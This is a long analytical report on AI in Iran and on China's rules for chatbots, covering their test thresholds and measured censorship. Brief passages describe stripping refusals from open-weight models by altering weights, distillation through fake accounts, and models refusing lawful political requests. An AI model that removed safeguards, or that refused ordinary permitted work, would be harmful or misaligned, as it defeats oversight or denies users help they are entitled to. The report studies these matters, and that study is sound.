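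At $100 million a year, Iran would need 80 years to invest the $8 billion its roadmap calls for. At the price HUMAIN is paying for chips, $100 million would buy enough for about 8 megawatts, but no one is allowed to sell them to Iran. Smugglers and middlemen can get some chips past the sanctions, but they charge extra for the risk, and a large cluster is much harder to hide than a small shipment.

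The target of 600,000 experts depends on people staying in Iran. Foreign companies and universities want engineers with these skills, and war and a weak currency give Iranian graduates good reasons to leave. Private firms could keep some of them at home, but Filter.Watch describes a commercial sector "starved of capital" while the state's apparatus for control advances rapidly.

Electricity is short too, although Iran has the world's second-largest reserves of natural gas. In November 2026 Pezeshkian gave an interview from a dark office and said he slept in his coat with the heating off, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *עם רובוט שקרא "מוות לישראל": המיצג הראוותני של איראן*. Meanwhile, Tehran was hosting a large technology fair, where a robot chanted slogans against Israel. A former senior Israeli intelligence officer told Ben Ari that the contrast reflects a dispute among Iran's leaders over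 how to cope with the siege. Perhaps it does, but governments also hold trade fairs in hard times to look normal.

The war has done physical damage as well. Press TV's *Iran's Pardis Technology Park develops over 110 new products despite wartime challenges* (2026) is a celebratory account of a year's output at a site near Tehran, but it reports "severe disruptions" from two rounds of American and Israeli attacks. Because Press TV is owned by the Iranian state, its admission of disruptions is more informative than its product count.

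The Iranian government has also held back the country's AI developers by cutting off the internet during protests and war, in blackouts that Recorded Future calls unprecedented. The blackouts make it harder for protesters to organise, but they also cut developers off from their customers, foreign open-weight models and shared code.

In March 2025 Iran's vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, presented a prototype of a national AI platform, and officials promised that it would keep working when the country was disconnected from the global internet. It would protect Iranian businesses if access were cut off from abroad. It would also let the government order its next internet blackout with less disruption. Qatar has published detailed test results for Fanar, but there seem to be none for the Iranian platform, so it is hard to say how good it is.

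### Is Iran in the top fourteen?

In June 2026 the vice-president for science said Iran was among the world's top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation", according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). The independent rankings that Recorded Future collected do not match this claim.

| Who made the ranking | What it measures | Iran's position |
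|---|---|---|
| Iran's vice-president for science, 2026 | "Knowledge creation" in AI | 12th to 14th |
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | How ready governments are to use AI | 91st of 193 |
| Global Innovation Index | Innovation across the economy | 64th |
| Stanford University | AI activity, development and impact | Not among the 36 countries covered |

The claims could both be true. "Knowledge creation" probably refers to research papers, and academics at Iran's many good universities publish a lot. A country can rank high for papers and still have few chips, little investment and no competitive model. The independent figures are also older, but two rounds of bombing are unlikely to have raised Iran's ranking.

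The broader measures matter more for the goal Ali Khamenei set, because a paper by a researcher in Tehran is available to everyone, including the California companies Iran wants to be independent of. Some of the obstacles also appear to be domestic. The Global Innovation Index ranks Iran 127th for its institutions and 131st for its regulatory environment, and sanctions can't fully explain either ranking.

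### War, propaganda and policing

Iran has had more success with uses of AI that don't need the best chips. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (July 2026) concludes that AI very likely sped up Iran's existing cyber operations, propaganda, warfare and domestic repression, and did not create new capabilities. The finding of no new capabilities is more believable because Recorded Future sells warnings about threats and so has a commercial reason to make them sound serious.

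The evidence that Iran uses AI is stronger for cyber operations than for weapons. Security firms and AI companies have documented Iranian groups using AI to research targets, write more convincing messages and produce code faster. In one campaign against Iranian activists, investigators judged that AI had helped the attackers work quickly but could not make up for their lack of technical understanding. Iran also claims to have AI in its drones and missiles, but nobody has independently confirmed that it used any in battle. Internet blackouts hide much of what happens inside the country.

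Recorded Future sees AI's clearest effect in propaganda. A group called Explosive Media makes animated videos in which Lego figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu suffer misfortunes. A representative told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer, and told the New Yorker that AI lets the group finish a two-minute video in about 24 hours. AI-made posts helped Iranian diplomats' accounts reach nearly a billion views in 50 days, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, but view counts don't measure persuasion.

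One of the diplomats' videos shows Jesus slapping Trump. Islam honours Jesus as a prophet, and many Muslim scholars forbid all images of prophets. Iranian clerics are more relaxed about this than most Sunni clerics, but the video is still striking coming from an Islamic republic. Iranian officials seem to tolerate irreverent AI content when the target is American.

Iran expanded AI surveillance at home during and after the 2022 protests, which began when a young woman died in the custody of the morality police. Recorded Future thinks these systems likely helped the government crush the January 2026 unrest. Its earlier study found that Iran had very likely also increased its use of AI to enforce public morality. This use directly serves official doctrine, although it can only make women cover their hair, not change what they believe.

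These uses help explain why sanctions haven't deterred Iran's rulers from pursuing AI. Sanctions reduce what AI can add to the economy, but faking a video or recognising a face takes far less computing than training a frontier model. Officials can also use these tools without giving the public an uncensored assistant. A government that feels under siege can therefore get much of the security benefit with little risk to religious belief.

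Iran's military, surveillance and hacking uses of AI do not fit the official argument about independence well. Recorded Future ties Iran's advances to Russian military technology and to surveillance equipment from Russia and China. Iranian hackers have used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, both American. In practice, Iran's leaders accept dependence on friendly states, and its hackers will use an enemy's models when they can get access.

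### The "invisible dictatorship"

In September 2026, the month the AI law reached the president, Iran warned that AI could bring about an "invisible dictatorship" and objected to its use in war, according to Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026). The warning appears to have come from the science minister, at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. Three weeks later, Mojtaba Khamenei asked for more AI for the police.

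The warning partly reflects a real grievance, since the United States has used AI in its attacks on Iran, and people under bombardment have good reason to want limits on such systems. Al-Alam's *قاليباف* (2026) reports that in October Qalibaf also threatened governments in the region with a response if they gave resources to AI companies "complicit" in killing Iranian children. He named no country, but Abu Dhabi and Riyadh own shares in American AI laboratories, and Iranian strikes had already damaged data centres in the Gulf.

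Iran's leaders may see no contradiction. If domination means foreign domination, then an American AI model that shapes Iranians' thinking is a dictatorship, while an Iranian camera that identifies a protester protects the community. Mojtaba Khamenei's description of police work as jihad fits that view. But Iranians who have to live under the cameras may not care who owns them, and "invisible dictatorship" is also a fair description of a state that can watch its citizens while it cuts off their internet.

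The warning would be more credible if Iran accepted outside scrutiny of its own systems. It has joined a China-led AI organisation in Shanghai, but Ali Khamenei described a global AI oversight body as a danger to prepare for. Such a body could inspect American military AI and also ask to see what Iran's police do with their data.

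## What does China require its AI models to say?

China's government makes companies control what their chatbots tell the public, rather than cutting off the internet as Iran's government does when it fears what people will read and write. China has published detailed instructions for doing this, including how many test questions a model may get wrong.

### The twelve values

Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold the core socialist values, which the Communist Party announced at its 2012 congress. There are twelve:

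- for the country: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for citizens: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship

Most governments could endorse the values on this list, but in China the party decides what the words mean. It uses "democracy" for a system that it leads permanently, so a chatbot that recommends competitive elections contradicts the party's definition.

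China's technical standard for AI services lists eight kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, because nobody could test a model for a value like friendship. The eight kinds include calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Most of the list protects the state or bans things that many countries ban, and none of it mentions values such as dedication or integrity.

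The Chinese Communist Party welcomes AI as technology, but its claim to rule depends partly on a particular account of Chinese history. In 2013 Xi Jinping, the party leader, told officials that the Soviet Union had collapsed partly because people came to reject Soviet history, Lenin and Stalin. The party calls this kind of rejection "historical nihilism".

A chatbot can give anyone who asks a forbidden account of the past, such as a summary of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. Censors can delete a web page or block a search term, but a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. The model may also have learned from foreign text that Chinese censors never saw. The government therefore has to control the model in advance.

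### The 2023 Interim Measures

In July 2023, seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main rules, called the Interim Measures. The rules cover generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. According to the translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values. The article also bans content that other laws already prohibit, including incitement to subversion, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".

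A provider is legally responsible for its chatbot's answers as if it had produced them itself. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report it to the authorities.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase is vague, but a general chatbot that anyone can ask about politics clearly fits it. The filing requirement is older than ChatGPT. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, traces it to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022.

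The measures' most important exception is in Article 2, which exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A steelmaker can run an unfiltered model on its furnace data, and a laboratory can train one for research.

### What the government gave up for growth

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023 (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*). Companies and lawyers discussed its problems in public (Sun and Zeng, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*). The final version appeared two months after the comment period closed.

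| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Political content | Must reflect the core socialist values | Must uphold the core socialist values |
| Truth | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy | Providers must take steps to improve both |
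| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden answers | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real names | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of its own |

The truth requirement would have been the most damaging. Every language model makes mistakes, so a literal reading would have made every chatbot illegal. Applying the rules to research would have been nearly as damaging, because a laboratory has to build a model before it can find out what the model gets wrong.

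The government gave up little political control in return. It dropped a ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but kept its requirements on values and its bans on subversion and separatism. In effect, companies could release models that sometimes made factual errors about subjects such as chemistry, but what the models said about the party still had to be acceptable to the government.

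The government probably softened the rules to promote growth. In the final version, it promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation and equal weight for development and security, and the signatories include the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry. But some of the changes only brought the rules into line with what was technically possible, and a government indifferent to growth might have had to make them too.

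### From a list of values to a test

The Interim Measures don't include instructions for testing a model. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, provided them in a technical document, TC260-003. Its English text is in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the new standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

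Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. EU regulators have many of the same concerns.

#### Screening the data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a downloadable dataset, a company checks a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection.

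The rule applies to the whole source. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles break Chinese rules, the company can't use the other 94% either, including harmless content such as football results. An October 2023 draft, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), would also have blacklisted the source.

The company then filters all the data it has collected. People inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

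#### Keywords and test questions

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, and the standard supplies none of the words, so the company has to work out what the censors would want on the list.

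The next requirement is a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, that covers all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all the risks.

This test applies to the model's own output, before any other program filters it. A company with an uncensored model therefore has to change the model itself to pass, usually by training it further on approved answers.

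#### Questions a model must and must not refuse

The standard also limits refusals, since refusing every awkward question is the easiest way to avoid a forbidden answer. The company builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each political risk and each form of discrimination. Testers draw 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

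The second bank contains questions the model should not refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse at most 5% of 300 such questions. A chatbot that refuses to answer whenever a user mentions the Communist Party would fail, so the company has to train it to give acceptable answers.

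### Which thresholds apply now?

The 2025 standard applies, but it kept almost all the numbers from 2024. What changed is their status.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Status in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy | Requirement |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% clean | Reference appendix |
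| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean | Reference appendix |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 for people, 1,000 for software | 90% acceptable | Pass mark is a requirement, sample sizes are in the appendix |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions not to refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

Only the 5% limit and the 90% pass mark appear in the main text. The keyword list and the question banks have also moved to the appendix, which is "for reference". The whole standard is officially only recommended, according to a vendor's listing, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). But the standard's introduction lists supporting the filing process among its purposes, and a company that wants approval has little reason to test whether the regulator treats the numbers as optional.

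The requirements of the 2025 standard leave out some of those in TC260-003, the 2024 document. They no longer bar companies from training on information that China blocks, or from building a service on another company's model if that model has not been filed. TC260-003 also told companies to suspend users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, but each company now sets its own limit. The new requirements also omit a passage that asked providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans or copy itself.

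A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2025 standard, as did Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. The companies' involvement may explain why the pass marks are achievable. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

### An invented model takes the test

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the minimum samples.

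| Test | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, marked by people | 900 of 1,000 | 913 | 905 | 909 |
| Acceptable answers, marked by software | 900 of 1,000 | 906 | 901 | 903 |
| Refusals of questions it must refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | 283 | 286 |
| Refusals of questions it must not refuse | At most 15 of 300 | 21 | 12 | 14 |
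| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version fails because it refuses 21 questions that it should have answered, perhaps about the constitution or a famous general. The company trains it to refuse less often, but the second version fails because it answers 17 questions that it should have refused. The third version satisfies both limits.

A model can also fail the test by chance. One that refuses 96% of forbidden questions in the long run would still fall below the required 95% in about one in seven random samples of 300 questions from a large bank.

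A model could give forbidden answers to half the questions on the eight political risks and still reach the 90% pass mark, if it made no other mistakes. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 on those risks, so a sample of 1,000 might contain about 200, and 100 wrong answers would leave the score at 90%. The party would hardly accept such a chatbot, so the written test can't be the only check.

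### How testing works in practice

A company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under TC260-003, three responsible people had to sign an in-house report, including the executive who served as the company's legal representative. A company that missed a requirement could explain why or show that another method worked equally well.

Officials then ask their own questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special CAC team had audited the company in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time, and the reason wasn't very clear, so its staff asked other companies what to do. The employee described the process as "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The company passed on its second attempt, after months.

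This is one anonymous account, but the standard makes it believable, because the pass marks are public but the forbidden words and the officials' questions are not. Vague rules also suit the censors, because a company that doesn't know exactly what is forbidden will probably censor more than it has to. The rule against excessive refusals gives the company a reason to answer more questions, but only on topics it expects to be on the test.

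The process seems to have become faster. In February 2026 Beijing's city government said it had introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing competes with Shanghai and Hangzhou for AI companies, so it has reason both to help them file quickly and to publicize a favorable average.

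By the end of 2025, providers had completed filing for 748 services, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Providers had also registered 955 applications that run on somebody else's filed model. These applications go through a simpler procedure with a local office.

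The regulator listed 497 newly completed filings in ten months, more than in all of 2025. A system meant to keep chatbots from the public would not let so many through. But the count doesn't show how hard the test is, because the regulator doesn't list the services that failed.

### What has changed since 2025

The government has added rules on labels, fines and companionship. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. The labels protect people from fakes and help the authorities trace a forbidden video to the service that made it.

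Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article that promises state support for AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. They also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. The higher fine matters for chatbots because the Interim Measures dropped their own small fines and refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

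In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. Yicai reports that the draft has a section on AI, which covers labelling and forbids companies from forcing AI services on users. The text published by Xinhua (2026) would make the party's leadership and the core socialist values guiding principles for all internet information services. It would require people who work for such services to keep to the "correct" political direction.

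#### Rules for AI companions

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The final version came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The government again narrowed the scope but kept the political requirements.

The final rules cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and explicitly exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, according to the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The draft, which the news site Huanqiu (2025) reproduced, required training data to reflect both the core socialist values and fine traditional Chinese culture. The final version keeps the requirement on socialist values but no longer requires the data to reflect traditional culture. It also newly prohibits companions from generating "historical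 nihilism" or content that violates those values.

Most of the other rules are about dependence. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must not flatter users so much that it damages the users' real relationships. When a user threatens suicide, the provider must intervene, offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft would have required a human to take over.

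These rules address the same worry about companionship that the Vatican raised in *Antiqua et Nova*, but they impose duties backed by fines of up to 200,000 yuan. The CAC's latest notice includes only one newly filed human-like service.

### Filtering for the public, freedom for industry

China relies on filtering for almost everything its public can use. Unlike the Gulf states, it makes foreign companies meet the same rules as Chinese ones. If a foreign service breaks them, Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities take technical measures against it, which means blocking it. Apple has chosen to comply, and in November 2026 it completed filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

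The government separated uses just as deliberately, since it wrote the distinction into the law after first proposing the opposite. It has since taken the same approach in its draft rules on AI companions, which left out companies' in-house systems and products for users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Whether the rules apply depends on who has access, regardless of the audience's size. For example, a bank can give 300,000 employees an unfiltered assistant, while a start-up with 300 public users may have to file with regulators.

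AI systems that the content rules don't cover still face other rules. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, new measures on AI ethics require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks, and some high-risk work needs an expert review. Those requirements concern people's behaviour, emotions and health more than loyalty to the party. The content rules don't restrict AI used to watch the public, such as police facial recognition.

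Public and industrial uses are harder to separate inside the model. Training a large model is expensive, so a company will often want to use the same one for both. If it does, it has to screen the data before training and adjust the model afterwards, and both steps affect what its industrial customers get. It could instead keep an unadjusted version for them. An employee of a Beijing start-up told the Financial Times in 2024 that its underlying model was very uninhibited, which made filtering extremely important. But if a company screened its training data to the official standard, even the unadjusted version would lack the material that was removed, such as foreign newspaper articles.

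## Does political control make models less capable?

Filtering a chatbot's political answers has little downside for a government as long as the model's other abilities stay intact. Critics think a state cannot force doctrine on its models without weakening those abilities.

The damage could come in four ways:

- lost training data, if companies throw out foreign newspapers or whole websites to satisfy the censors
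- unwanted refusals, if a model mistakes a harmless question for a political one
- engineering time, if staff write test questions and wait for approval when they could be improving the model
- distorted reasoning outside politics, if a model that has learned to evade some facts becomes less reliable about others

China is the best place to look for these costs, because it has detailed content rules and also trains models near the frontier.

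### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

Pan and Xu make the most detailed comparison in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

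Thirty of the questions were on milder topics that a censored Chinese search engine covers. On those, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the model came from. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

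Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely wrong. DeepSeek gave them 22% of the time, but Baichuan and ChatGLM did so only 8% of the time, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. Some wrong answers disputed the question, such as one that said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That error may not be deliberate, since a model trained on almost no text about Liu has to guess.

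CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek in September 2025. It used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones, though V3.1's 5% rate in English is still low.

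The language of the question can matter a lot. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The requests were for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, and only the city names and the word for the government changed between versions. In English, these four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but sent the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern,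 refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the answers were evasive but not outright refusals, compared with 2% in English, so a study that counts only refusals would miss much of the control.

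Refusals seem to be rare outside politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how models handled material from Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. In one odd exception, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

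### When someone else runs the model

Developers train some political control into the model itself and build some into the service around it. Pan and Xu found, for example, that some questions made Ernie Bot's service end the conversation and erase it. Alibaba's service sometimes returns an error code instead of Qwen's answer.

An open-weight download includes only the political controls trained into the model. Foreign companies can run Chinese models on their own servers, and Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips already help these models spread. A company in Texas that runs Qwen this way avoids Alibaba's filters but keeps whatever Qwen learned in training, including what to refuse.

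The new operator can change those habits too. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warns that users can remove refusals from open-weight models by altering the weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with another US House committee, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Both are worried about hacking and weapons, but the same methods should work on political refusals.

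Knowledge that screening kept out of the training data is harder to restore, because the new operator would have to retrain the model on the missing material or let it search the web. A slant is also harder to spot than a refusal, especially after somebody has adapted and renamed the model.

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions it had avoided. Perplexity reported that R1's scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same. If the political training had been holding R1 back, undoing some of it might have raised those scores. But the retraining could not show what R1 would have learned from data that DeepSeek never used.

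### How far behind are Chinese models?

China leads in open-weight models. In April 2026 the three best were all Chinese, and the top two scored six points below the leading American model on an index that combines several tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

Closed American models are ahead of all of them. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as an American model from December 2025. The table compares GLM-5.2's percentage scores in CAISI's tests with those of two American models.

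| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Cybersecurity puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

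GLM-5.2 roughly equals the American models in mathematics and science, where all three score close to full marks, but falls well behind in programming and cybersecurity. It does worst relative to GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train for it.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about the gap. V4 Pro was two months behind American models on the tests DeepSeek selected and eight months behind on those CAISI selected. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

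By December the gap looked much wider. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December the ten highest scores on Artificial Analysis's index all belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47, a gap of 18 points compared with four in January.

Part of that change comes from a new version of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. It gives more weight to private questions and to long tasks that a model must complete by itself. But the gap also grew under the new version, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. CAISI may be biased because it is a US government agency, but Huxiu is a Chinese outlet with no obvious reason to exaggerate an American lead.

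### Chips or doctrine?

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, which alone could explain the gap. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is five times what ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. More chips let a company train larger models, run more experiments and give its models more practice at long tasks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months and links it to export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on copying from American models.

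The subjects in which Chinese models lag also suggest that the cause is chips rather than political control. Political control should do the most harm in history, law and current affairs, whereas CAISI found the largest gaps in programming, cybersecurity and abstract puzzles, which have little to do with the Communist Party. But CAISI's capability tests didn't cover history or law, so they could have missed a gap there.

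The timing also suggests that something other than political control widened the gap. China's main content standard has hardly changed since November 2025, yet the gap grew sharply in autumn 2026. American companies released a series of new models in those weeks, and Huxiu adds that they increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, which takes a lot of computing.

Freedom from Chinese censorship is also not enough to put a company at the top. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and European developers aren't subject to it, but none of them had a model in the top ten on 8 December. Censorship doesn't easily explain differences in running costs either. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

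The engineering time spent on political controls probably has a small effect. Approval in Beijing takes two months on average, so if every new model had to wait that long before release, the wait could explain at most two of the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones in Epoch AI's average. The real share is probably smaller, because a company can publish a model's weights abroad or sell the model to businesses while it waits for approval. The wait would also delay a model's release without making the model less capable.

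Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that political control has not distorted the models' reasoning. They asked the Chinese models to classify requests by whether they involved organising people, but not to help with them. The three models that completed the exercise correctly classified plain criticism of the government 95% of the time. In the main experiment, however, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests for help with such criticism. Their training seems to have changed what they are willing to do without removing their ability to tell criticism from organising. The test covered only political categories, so it can't rule out subtler damage elsewhere.

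Lost training data is the hardest effect of political control to measure, because companies don't publish what they throw out. Most code, mathematics and scientific papers should pass the official screening, but news and history are more likely to fail. Censorship also makes the Chinese-language internet a worse source of training data for foreign developers, so it affects the leading American models too. *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

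Copying from American models makes the effect of censorship harder to measure. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The House Committee on Homeland Security alleges that Chinese companies have used fake accounts to do this on a large scale, and that much of their apparent progress depends on it. If so, the scores of Chinese models may hide some of the effect of censorship, because their developers can copy abilities from the models of companies that don't have to follow Chinese rules. The effect would then become easier to see as American companies stop the copying. But slower progress after that would not prove that censorship was to blame, since copying also reduces the number of chips a developer needs.

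A fair test would train the same model twice on the same chips, with and without the official screening, but nobody seems to have published one. Until somebody does, the most likely explanation is that chips account for most of the gap and political control for little. A Chinese official who wants better models for industry therefore has more reason to worry about chips than about the requirement that models uphold core socialist values.

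### Costs that benchmarks miss

The tests used to rank models mostly cover mathematics, science and programming. A model can do well on all of them and still produce the false answer that Liu Xiaobo was a weapons scientist. Pan and Xu argue that the harm falls mainly on people who know little about politics. A well-informed user who asks about Liu is often testing the chatbot and learns nothing from a refusal, but a student who wants background may believe the false answer.

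The government may also lose information. Chinese censors have concentrated on stopping people from organising and have often tolerated complaints about officials, partly because complaints show the leadership where local government is failing. A chatbot that won't help a resident write a complaint blocks that information. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make chatbots refuse too much because a forbidden answer could get the developers into trouble.

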